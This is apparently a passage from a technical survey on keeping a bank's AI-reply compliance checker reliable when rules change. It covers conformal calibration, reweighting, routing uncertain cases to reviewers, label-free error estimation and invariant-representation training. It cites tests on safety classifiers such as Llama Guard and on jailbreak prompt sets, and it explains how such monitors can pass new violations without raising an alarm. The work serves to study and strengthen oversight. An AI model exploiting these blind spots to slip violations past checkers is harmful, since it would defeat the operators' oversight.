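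If overlap fails for only some of the replies, reweighting can make the result worse. Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly worsen it on another, even when both tasks give the learner exactly the same data.

Two rules for the bank show how this can happen. Suppose 60% of old replies name one product and violate the old rule because they amount to recommendations. The other 40% compare three products and comply. The only available checkers flag every reply that names at least a set number of products. Flagging everything gets 40% of old replies wrong, while passing everything gets 60% wrong, so ordinary training picks the checker that flags everything.

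Among the new replies, 5% name one product, 10% name three, and 85% name two, which no old reply did. After reweighting, the old three-product replies count for twice as much as the one-product replies, so training picks "pass everything". Rule A allows two-product replies and rule B forbids them:

| Rule | Error on new replies without reweighting | Error on new replies with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
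| A | 95% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 90% |

Both rules agree with every old verdict, and the new replies are the same under both, so the bank can't tell in advance whether reweighting will help.

### Estimated weights in practice

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor for changes in the scores and, separately, a reweighting step for use after an alarm. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In 694 of 800 runs, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It can't detect a change in verdicts alone, because a fixed-rule checker's scores stay the same.

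The reweighting step used 300 old prompts, 200 new ones and four safety checkers. A simple classifier estimated the ratios from each checker's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. For Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation, the classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt had a ratio near zero. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all became 0.1, which is equivalent to not reweighting. This failure is easy to miss because the effective sample size, which normally falls when weights go wrong, was at its maximum of 300.

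A classifier can separate two groups of prompts perfectly even if they differ little. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a flat boundary can almost always separate 500 points into any two groups. Leong saw part of this effect after splitting one set of prompts at random. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the classifier correctly classified 94% of the prompts it had trained on but did no better than chance on others.

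Leong then compressed the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most. The method returns a set of labels for each prompt, and coverage is the share of prompts whose set includes the true label. The target was 90%. On a collection of public jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions instead of 32, the weights for both checkers collapsed again.

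These gains are weak evidence that the correction works. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the prompts. A method that always returned both "harmful" and "harmless" would have 100% coverage, and Leong did not measure how often this one returned both. Leong also tested the compression on only one kind of shift and describes the method as a heuristic without a guarantee.

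Lin, Li and colleagues keep the new case's weight from dominating by replacing it with the largest weight of any old case. For a 5% miss target, their formula implies that the threshold must flag everything if the effective sample size is below 19, and that a size of 361 is always enough to avoid this. They tested the method with 16 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for 272 pairs of subjects per model. Ordinary calibration often fell short of its 90% coverage target, in more than half of the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage, most where ordinary calibration had done worst, but some pairs still fell short. This is good evidence that reweighting helps when the subject matter changes, but it isn't evidence about new rules, because the correct answer to each exam question stays the same.

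If the new cases come from known groups in unknown proportions, the bank doesn't have to estimate a ratio for every possible input. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate those proportions and use them to weight each group's calibration scores. Their guarantee holds if the estimated proportions are right on average for every mixture that could occur. In tests on 100 mixtures of 26 image groups, the method met its 95% target, while ordinary calibration missed it on some mixtures. Using the hardest group's threshold for every case was also safe, but far more cautious than necessary. Either approach could suit a rule whose violations are all of known kinds, but neither covers the wider ban, because no mixture of old violations contains the new kind.

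A correction may restore average coverage without restoring it for every class. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated image classifiers on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage was about 86%, against a target of 90%, but coverage of the worst class was zero, and 10% to 12% of classes were below 70%. A method that also used unlabelled sketches raised the average to about 90%, but coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. Setting a separate threshold for each class on photographs did not help. With labelled sketches, coverage of the worst class reached 75%.

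Sharma and Dutta did not test density ratios, so weighting might do better. But none of the measures they took on photographs was much help in predicting which classes would fail. Likewise, a bank could correct its checker's average miss rate and still have a kind of violation that the checker never catches. It might not find that kind without new labels.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

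The checker could instead decide only the cases it is sure of and leave the rest to a person. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this with language models that choose from a list of options. They start with a strict limit on uncertainty and loosen it step by step while labelled data show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the model's decisions are wrong. This guarantee holds if new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the method has not seen.

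Saeed and colleagues counted failures in nine shifted settings with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model. A test failed if the error rate exceeded 10%. With an uncertainty score trained to predict errors, a small model failed 5 tests and a larger one failed 3. The small model decided 38% of cases and the larger one 56%. When the score was the model's highest probability instead, failures rose to 15 for the small model and 5 for the larger one. These counts are only a rough guide because the 27 tests share many of the same cases.

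Abstention fails when the model is confidently wrong. On two unfamiliar tasks, 30% to 60% of the small model's most confident decisions were wrong. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, and their full system abstained on only about 40% of these cases. Similarly, a checker that still applies the bank's old rule gives the newly banned share-fund reply a low violation score and passes it with confidence, so the reply never reaches a reviewer.

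A limit on errors among decided cases is also different from a limit on the miss rate, which is the share of violations the checker passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are violations. The checker decides 600 replies and leaves the rest to reviewers, and its only errors are passing 30 violations. Only 5% of its decisions are wrong, but it has missed 60% of the violations, even if reviewers catch the other 20.

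The bank can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the checker's confidence by choosing replies for review at random. If each unflagged reply has a 95% chance of going to a person, and that person recognises every violation, the expected miss rate is at most 5% under any rule. If the checker already catches half of the new violations, reviewing 90% of unflagged replies is enough, but the bank can't know the checker's catch rate until people have judged some replies under the new rule. Random review is expensive, but it produces the labels the bank needs to recalibrate.

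## Can unlabelled data show how far the guarantee has slipped?

Before paying for random review, the bank wants a rough idea of how badly its checker does under the new rule. It has many unlabelled replies and the text of both rules. It could measure how far the new data lie from the old and treat a large distance as a warning, or it could try to estimate the checker's error directly.

### Distances between old and new replies

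To get the proxy A-distance, the bank mixes equal numbers of old and new replies and trains a classifier to tell which are new. It then measures the classifier's error e on replies held back from training. The distance is

2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that does no better than chance has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.1 gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives the maximum of 2.

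The formula follows from how the error e is calculated. If the classifier labels a share a of the new replies and a share b of the old ones as new, e is half of (1 − a) + b, so a − b = 1 − 2e. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) define the H-divergence as twice the largest such difference that any classifier in a class can reach. The HΔH-divergence in the domain adaptation bound is the same quantity for classifiers that predict where two checkers disagree. Shui and colleagues note that the H-divergence generally can't be estimated exactly, which is why researchers use the proxy.

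The measured distance depends on the classifier. In the example of alternating points on a line, a single threshold can hardly separate old from new, so the distance is close to 0. A classifier flexible enough to learn every point would give a distance of 2. It also matters that the error is measured on held-back replies, because a flexible classifier can memorise the replies it trained on, and its error on those could give a large distance even between two random halves of the same data.

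The distance can be large even when the guarantee still holds. If the bank's assistant starts every reply with a new greeting, a classifier can perfectly separate the new replies from the old ones, although no verdict has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. The bank turns each reply into an embedding and computes the similarity k of each pair, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Leong uses the common Gaussian form, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls. Then

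MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

If replies from the same period have an average similarity of 0.40 and replies from different periods 0.35, MMD² is 0.10. With this kernel, the true value is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Given enough data, MMD can therefore detect a change that doesn't affect the checker's scores. However, the error bound based on MMD in the survey by Redko and colleagues also contains a term that, like λ, cannot be estimated.

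The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares only the violation scores. Let F(s) be the share of replies that score s or less. The distance is the largest gap between the old and new versions of this curve:

D = max |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|

If 90% of old replies and 82% of new ones score 0.5 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.08. For the bank, this means the share of flagged replies can change by at most 8 percentage points at any threshold. But flagged replies include both caught violations and false alarms, so D alone doesn't limit the miss rate.

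For rule-reading checkers, the KS distance can be larger for one that works than for one that fails. In the earlier example of two checkers under the wider ban, D is about 0.08 for the one that understands the new text and zero for the one that ignores it, so the bank would get a warning only about the checker that works.

### Distances between rule texts

The bank could instead compare the rules themselves, before the assistant drafts any replies under the new one. A common measure of the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

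But a small change in wording can change many verdicts. Deleting "named" from "never recommend a named investment product" widens the ban. Conversely, the bank's lawyers might rewrite the original sentence as a page of defined terms without changing its meaning. A good embedding model should place the lawyers' version fairly close to the original, but not necessarily closer than the ban that differs by one word.

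The table compares these two revisions, ignoring sampling noise and assuming that the replies stay the same.

| Measure | Ban widened | Ban reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance or MMD between replies | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy A-distance between pairs of rule and reply | 2 | 2 |
| KS distance for a fixed-rule checker | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between rule texts | probably small | possibly large |
| Share of replies whose correct verdict changes | 8% | 0% |

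None of the distances separates the harmful revision from the harmless one, and the text distance may rank them in the wrong order. Albuquerque and colleagues account for this in their bound on error in unseen domains by including a separate term for the mismatch between old and new labels. That term disappears only if each input's correct label stays the same.

Resemblance between rules is a poor guide in practice too. Song and colleagues' image checkers failed on a reversed privacy policy, even though it covered the same documents as the old policies.

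### The share of verdicts that change

The last row of the table is the quantity the bank wants, the disagreement share d, which is the share of replies on which the two rules require different verdicts. If the replies stay the same, a fixed-rule checker's new error lies between |d − old error| and d + old error. For example, if d is 8% and the old error is 3%, the new error is between 5% and 11%.

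If both rules are programs that run on recorded facts, the bank can compute d exactly. Suppose a rule requires quoted interest rates to lie between 2% and 4%, and the bank lowers the upper limit to 3.5%. It can count the replies that quote a rate above 3.5% and up to 4%. But it can also compute the correct verdict on every new reply and use those verdicts as labels to recalibrate.

Sometimes the bank can bound d without knowing any verdicts. Suppose an amendment changes only what the assistant may tell customers under 25, who receive 3% of the replies. At most 3% of verdicts can change, so a fixed-rule checker with an old error of 3% has a new error of at most 6% if the replies stay the same. The unlabelled data therefore give a guarantee on the error, but a much weaker one on the miss rate. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies were violations and the checker missed 5% of them, an average of 0.5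 per 100 replies. If all 3 replies to young customers become violations and the checker passes them, it misses 3.5 of 13 violations, or 27%.

For rules written in ordinary language, the bank could run a rule-reading checker on the same replies under both texts and count how often its verdict changes. This estimate of d is only as good as the checker's reading of the rules. A checker that doesn't use the new text would give an estimate of zero. In the tests built from policy flips, one image checker came close to this, rarely changing its verdict when the policy changed.

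### Estimating the error without labels

Methods that estimate error directly face a similar obstacle. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even someone who knows the old labelled data and the new inputs perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the new labels. Estimating a checker's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible checker.

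They also showed that no method works for every kind of shift, and the same limit applies to estimating the miss rate. Suppose half of the old replies are pushy and half are neutral, and that 80% of the pushy replies and 20% of the neutral ones are violations. The checker flags exactly the pushy replies, so it misses 20% of violations. Now suppose 68% of the new replies are pushy. If pushy and neutral replies are as likely to be violations as before, the miss rate falls to about 11%. If violations have become more common but are as likely to be pushy as before, it stays at 20%. The unlabelled replies are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which miss rate is correct, even when the rule stays the same.

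Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about the labels. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common one is that the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. Each method below adds a more specific assumption.

**Average thresholded confidence.** Garg and colleagues estimate the new error from a model's confidence in its verdicts. They use labelled old data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is the estimated new error. If the bank's checker has an old error of 3%, the bank sets the threshold so that 3% of old replies fall below it. If 7% of new replies fall below it, the estimated new error is 7%.

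The method assumes that this match between low confidence and error still holds after the shift. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model where only a misleading feature changes, and they describe a change in the informative feature that makes the estimate of accuracy too high. In their tests, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. CivilComments is the closest of their datasets to content moderation. The gap was also larger when new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar class, ranging from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 for familiar subtypes. A bank whose new rule covers a new subject should expect errors closer to the larger ones.

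**Agreement between models.** The simplest version trains two copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds, and estimates the error as the fraction of new cases on which they disagree. It assumes that the models' confidence is well calibrated on the new data. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, the average gap between estimated and true error was 16.7 points on CivilComments and 17.9 on Amazon reviews. The method cannot count errors that both copies make. For example, if both learned that recommending a kind of product is allowed, both wrongly pass the share-fund reply.

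*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many models instead. For each pair of models, it compares how often the two agree on old cases with how often they agree on new ones. When these rates are plotted against each other, the points lie close to a line across many kinds of shift, and for neural networks the same line also relates old accuracy to new accuracy. For example, suppose pairs that agree on 90% of old cases agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of old cases agree on 88% of new ones. A model with 97% accuracy on old cases would then have an estimated 91% on new ones. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. The method depends on the agreement line matching the accuracy line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that the lines did not match for model families other than neural networks, and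 checking whether they match requires labelled new cases.

**The disagreement-based bound.** Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper limit instead of a best guess. The bound uses the critic described earlier, which contradicts the checker on new cases but not on old ones. With n labelled old cases, m unlabelled new ones and an accepted chance of failure δ, the bound is

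new error ≤ old error + critic's extra disagreement + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

For δ = 1%, the last term is 7.6 percentage points with 2,000 cases of each kind and 3.4 points with 10,000. The bound assumes that the checker's extra disagreement with the true labels is no larger than its extra disagreement with the critic.

On image datasets, the true error was at or below this cautious bound in 99% of cases, whereas average thresholded confidence gave an estimate at least as high as the true error in only 30%. When that method overestimated accuracy, it did so by 8.4 points on average. The bound is looser, however, with an average gap from the true error of 15 points instead of 6.7. For networks trained to make old and new features look alike, the bound held in only 75% of cases, because such training removes the differences that the critic uses.

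*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* repeated these experiments and found that the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small. The flaw it identified in the critic's training objective affects only problems with more than two classes, so a checker that only flags or passes would not be affected.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Their experiments are good evidence that the assumption usually holds for changes in images, but they aren't evidence about a new compliance rule, where someone has deliberately changed the correct verdicts.

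All these methods fail under the wider ban. If the replies stay the same, a fixed-rule checker's confidence stays the same, and so does its agreement with any other model. Average thresholded confidence still gives an error of 3%, and the line from agreement implies no loss of accuracy. The critic's extra disagreement is zero apart from sampling noise, so the bound is 3% plus the sampling term. With very large samples, the bank would have a bound close to 3%, although the true error is between 5% and 11%.

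### Tests on safety classifiers and language models

A checker that reads the rules at least receives something new when it meets an unfamiliar rule, so its confidence could fall. The closest test on safety checkers is *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), which trained separate models to predict whether a checker's verdict was right. It used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text, and treated each in turn as the unlabelled new data.

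GPT-5.4, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, was the best predictor. It correctly judged whether gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict was right in up to 83% of cases, compared with 69% for always trusting the verdict. The predictors that returned probabilities were much less useful for estimating overall accuracy. Even the best had an average gap of about 21 percentage points between predicted and actual correctness. An estimate that far off is of little use to a bank that has promised a miss rate of 5%.

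The same predictors were better at ranking verdicts by reliability. Keeping only the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the checker, held the error rate to 10%. However, Faulkner and colleagues used the test data's labels to find these cut-offs, which an operator without labels couldn't do. They recommend the method for ranking verdicts and deciding when to abstain, not for measuring accuracy. Their datasets differ mainly in the kind of attack, and the predictors receive the case and the verdict but not the text of the rule, so a new rule could well be harder for them to handle.

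Even the ranking can fall to about chance when the task changes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked language models whether a program met its specification, which resembles asking whether a reply obeys a rule. They then trained predictors of whether the model's verdict was right, and measured the probability that a correct verdict gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For gpt-oss-20b, a predictor based on the model's internal state achieved 0.83 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.48 on another. When only the programming language changed, the average fell less, from 0.77 to 0.67. No predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably between the benchmarks.

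Some results are more encouraging. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) bases confidence on agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed, the method lost its formal guarantee, but its calibration error was 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence separately for each class and report accurate estimates under a range of domain shifts. Per-class calibration should suit the bank, which needs a miss rate and not just an overall accuracy. In both papers, the inputs changed but the task stayed the same.

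Another option is to compare the mix of verdicts with the mix in the old data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) does this because estimates based on confidence alone underestimate the error. The method improves on earlier ones for radar, but may not detect errors that leave the proportions unchanged. Suppose that, out of every 100 replies, a revised rule bans 8 that used to be allowed and allows 8 that used to be banned. The share of violations stays the same, although 16% of the verdicts have changed.

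Unlabelled data may also be unable to repair a threshold that has clearly stopped working. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a small classifier that decides when a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, its accuracy was 14% at the old threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen for the new data. The scores were still informative, but choosing the better threshold required labels. One label-free correction failed because it relied on the share of positive verdicts at the broken threshold.

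### Alarms and their limits

These measures are therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to supporting a guarantee, and the alarms can be misleading. Leong's monitor, which tracks the KS distance, took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change when it compared 100 scores at a time. On streams without a change, it raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of runs, depending on the classifier. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the threshold was reset on representative data. The new prompts in the main test were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so even a classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm.

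If the inputs stay the same, an alarm may have nothing to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When only the correct outcomes changed, its monitoring detected 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a checker still works.

Alarms are most useful for changes that nobody has announced, such as a new style of jailbreak. The bank already knows when its new rule takes effect, but it needs judged replies to find out how many violations now get through. Reviewers can still use unlabelled data to find problems quickly, by looking at replies on which two checkers disagree or one checker's verdict differs between the old and new texts. But replies chosen this way are not a random sample of violations, so the bank can't use their scores directly in split conformal calibration.

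## Why does making features look the same across rules fail?

An operator could train the checker to remove the distance between old and new cases instead of measuring it. A neural network turns each input into internal features, a list of numbers from which its last layers compute the verdict. If old and new cases had indistinguishable features, a checker that did well on the old ones might also do well on the new ones. Features whose distribution is the same in every domain are called an invariant representation. A domain can be a hospital, a website or, for the bank, a rule.

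### Two ways to train for invariance

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the best-known method, DANN, which trains three networks together. A feature extractor turns inputs into features, a label classifier predicts the verdict from the features, and a domain classifier uses the same features to predict whether a case is old or new. Training makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the extractor so that the label classifier makes fewer mistakes and the domain classifier makes more:

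extractor's loss = label loss on old cases − weight · domain classifier's loss

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible in a single training run. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the training signal by −1 on the way back. DANN needs labels only for the old cases.

If DANN succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance and the proxy A-distance between old and new features is zero. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) explains how the bound on new error motivated this approach. Ordinary training reduces the old error, alignment reduces the divergence, and researchers usually assumed that the remaining term, λ, was small.

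*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) takes a different approach, known as IRM. It allows the features to be distributed differently in each domain, but the same classifier on top of them must be the best one in every domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for the usual loss functions, this means any feature value found in two domains must have the same average label in both. For a checker, that feature value must indicate the same probability of a violation in both domains. This would make the labelling term in Zhao and colleagues' version of the bound zero.

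The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The model must classify each digit as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training data, produces a model that relies on colour and is wrong on 90% of test images. A model that relies on the digit's shape is wrong on 25% of images in every domain. IRM should produce a model that relies on shape, because the link between colour and label varies between domains. The bank's checker could make a similar mistake if most compliant replies in the old data happened to include a risk warning.

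### How alignment can create errors

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which perfect alignment ruins an easy problem. The inputs are numbers spread evenly over the range shown.

| | Old domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Violations | above −0.5 | below 1.5 |
| Features after alignment | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Violations among the features | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

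A checker that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. The extractor then adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. This gives the features identical distributions, but any verdict on a feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The old and new error rates therefore add up to 100%, so a checker that is perfect on old cases is wrong on every new one. The bound still holds because aligning the features raised λ from 0 to 1.

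In a better alignment, the extractor would subtract each new input from 2. The features would match just as closely, and a single checker would be right in both domains. But DANN's training objective gives both alignments the same score, and only labelled new cases could show which one is right. The reversed privacy policy in Song and colleagues' test is a real example where the same feature should get opposite verdicts.

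If violations are more common under one rule than the other, no choice of alignment can avoid errors. Zhao and colleagues proved that

old error + new error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

whenever d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For violation rates p and q,

d_labels² = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

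where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose 5% of replies break the old rule and 30% break the new one. Then H is 0.286 at 5%, 0.881 at 30% and 0.669 at the midpoint of 17.5%, so d_labels² is about 0.085. With perfectly aligned features, the two errors must add up to at least half of that, or 4.3%.

A direct argument gives a much stronger result, that the checker's error rates under the two rules must add up to at least 25%. If the features have the same distribution under both rules, the checker flags the same share of replies under both. If it flags 5%, it can be perfect under the old rule, but in every 100 replies it misses at least 25 of the 30 that violate the new rule, a miss rate of at least 83%. If it flags 30%, it can be perfect under the new rule, but it raises at least 25 false alarms per 100 replies under the old one. Any flag rate in between splits these errors between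 the two rules, and the total is still at least 25%.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general inequality of this kind, in which the gap between label distributions is at most the gap between feature distributions plus the two errors. If the total variation distance between old and new features were 10 points instead of zero, the errors in the example would still add up to at least 15%.

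Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their counterexample, where half the cases in each domain are violations, the bound is zero although the true total error is 100%. They also prove that the bound still holds when old and new cases use separate extractors.

Sicilia and colleagues note in DANN's favour that nobody knows how much alignment raises λ in practice, and that a modified version of DANN weights the cases to allow for different label rates. If the bank weighted its old cases so that 30% were violations, the argument about flag rates would no longer apply. But the bank would have to estimate that 30% without judging any new replies, and equal rates didn't prevent the failure in the counterexample.

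Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between three datasets with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even though accuracy on the old training data kept improving. They saw similar declines on artificially unbalanced datasets. An operator would need labelled new cases to find the peak and stop training there.

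The bank would keep its calibrated miss rate if just the features of violations had the same distribution under both rules, because their scores would then also have the same distribution and the old threshold would miss the same share. One variant of DANN aligns each class separately, but the bank could apply it to the new rule only if it already knew which new replies were violations.

### What IRM needs in order to work

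IRM allows the share of flagged cases to differ between domains, so the 25% argument doesn't rule it out. The difficulty with IRM is finding the right features from a limited number of training domains, which are called environments in this literature.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features of each case have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of other, incidental features varies by environment. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the extractor is linear, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than incidental features, even with unlimited data from every environment. With 19 old rules, the bank could have at most 18 incidental features for IRM to work. Ordinary text probably has many more, such as length, tone, greetings and product names.

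This threshold comes from counting equations. Each environment puts one condition on the weights of the incidental features. If there are at least as many weights as conditions, some weighted combination satisfies them all, and the same classifier is then best for that combination in every training environment. Adding this combination to the right features also lowers the training error, so IRM selects the result over the predictor it was meant to find.

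For non-linear feature extractors, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores incidental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It differs from the right predictor on so few training cases that IRM's penalty is almost zero. In distant environments it behaves like a model from ordinary training, and if the incidental correlations reverse there, it can be wrong on about 97% of cases. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce this predictor. But a large network could similarly use an unfamiliar rule text as a signal to switch to behaviour that training on the old rules never penalised.

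In practice, IRM also uses an easier objective than the one in its definition. Checking that a classifier is the best possible one in every environment is expensive, so the practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a factor w and measures how the loss changes near w = 1:

total loss = sum over environments of [loss + γ · (slope of the loss at w = 1)²]

A slope of zero means slightly larger or smaller scores wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this condition is weaker than it looks, using an example with two yes-or-no clues. The first clue is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The second is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, but 90% of the time in the test environment.

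| Model | Squared loss in training | Squared loss in the test |
|---|---|---|
| IRM as defined | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with the slope forced to zero | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Adding more training environments doesn't help if they are similar. IRMv1's solution stays the same no matter how many environments are added, as long as the second clue is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

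All three models give the same verdicts at the default threshold, and their losses differ only because their scores do. If a bank calibrates its own threshold, only the order of the scores matters, and IRMv1 and ordinary training give the same order. With a target miss rate of 5%, either model passes a violation only when both clues are wrong. This happens 10% × 20% = 2% of the time in the first training environment, but 10% × 90% = 9% of the time in the test environment, which is above the target. IRM as defined uses only the first clue, so its miss rate stays at 10% in every environment, and the bank could reach 5% only by flagging every reply.

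Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks with IRMv1. On the original Colored MNIST problem, IRMv1 gave a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. On a version built from the two-clue example, it did better than the theory predicts, but only about as well as ordinary training.

### Results on benchmarks

Most tests of these methods concern domain generalization, where no cases from the new domain are available, not even unlabelled ones. DANN can then only align the old domains with each other. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the distances between old domains don't appear in the bound that motivated DANN. A later bound by Albuquerque and colleagues includes those distances, but also the distance from the new domain to the old ones, which nobody can measure before the new cases arrive.

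Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) because earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. They tried 20 random settings of each method per held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy on held-out domains. CORAL, a relative of DANN, matches the means and covariances of the features across domains.

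| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All seven, settings chosen with test labels | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

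Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method's average beat ordinary training's by more than one point, however they chose the settings. IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST appeared only when they chose its settings using labelled cases from the test domain. Even then, IRM did almost two points worse than ordinary training on the other six datasets. A bank that had labelled cases under its new rule could use them to recalibrate instead.

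Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested IRM and CORAL on nine of the ten datasets in *WILDS*, which have more natural changes, such as new hospitals, cameras and users. IRM did worse than ordinary training on eight and CORAL on seven. Some of the differences were within the variation between runs, but the largest were substantial. For naming animals in photographs from new cameras, IRM had an F1 of 0.15, compared with 0.31 for ordinary training.

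The exception was CivilComments, the dataset closest to content moderation. Accuracy for the demographic group with the worst results rose from 56.0% to 65.6% with CORAL and 66.3% with IRM. But Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to their implementation drawing extra training examples from small groups. A method that gave more weight to the worst group reached 70.0%.

These networks are now old, but later studies have not reversed the result. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that earlier experiments had used overly large training batches, and that smaller ones raised the average accuracy of seven IRM variants on Colored MNIST from 67.0% to 68.4%. They also warn that testing in a single environment can give a false impression of invariance, and cite findings that many variants do poorly in large, deep networks, the kind used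 for modern checkers.

In 2025, Vuong and colleagues reported average accuracies on five DomainBed datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training, 62.6% for DANN and 61.6% for IRM. Their own method, which aligns features only among cases with similar predictions so that different label rules do less harm, reached 64.6%. SWAD, a simpler technique that averages a network's weights from different points in training, reached 66.9% without alignment. Adding DANN to SWAD left accuracy almost unchanged at 66.8%, and adding IRM reduced it to 65.4%.

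Vuong and colleagues think invariance methods fail because they can discard information that the new domain requires. Their clearest evidence comes from penalizing the amount of information that features keep about the input. They trained networks on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. Making the penalty 100 times as strong reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1%, but accuracy on held-out photographs barely changed. Good accuracy in one new domain therefore doesn't show that a network has kept the features it needs in another.

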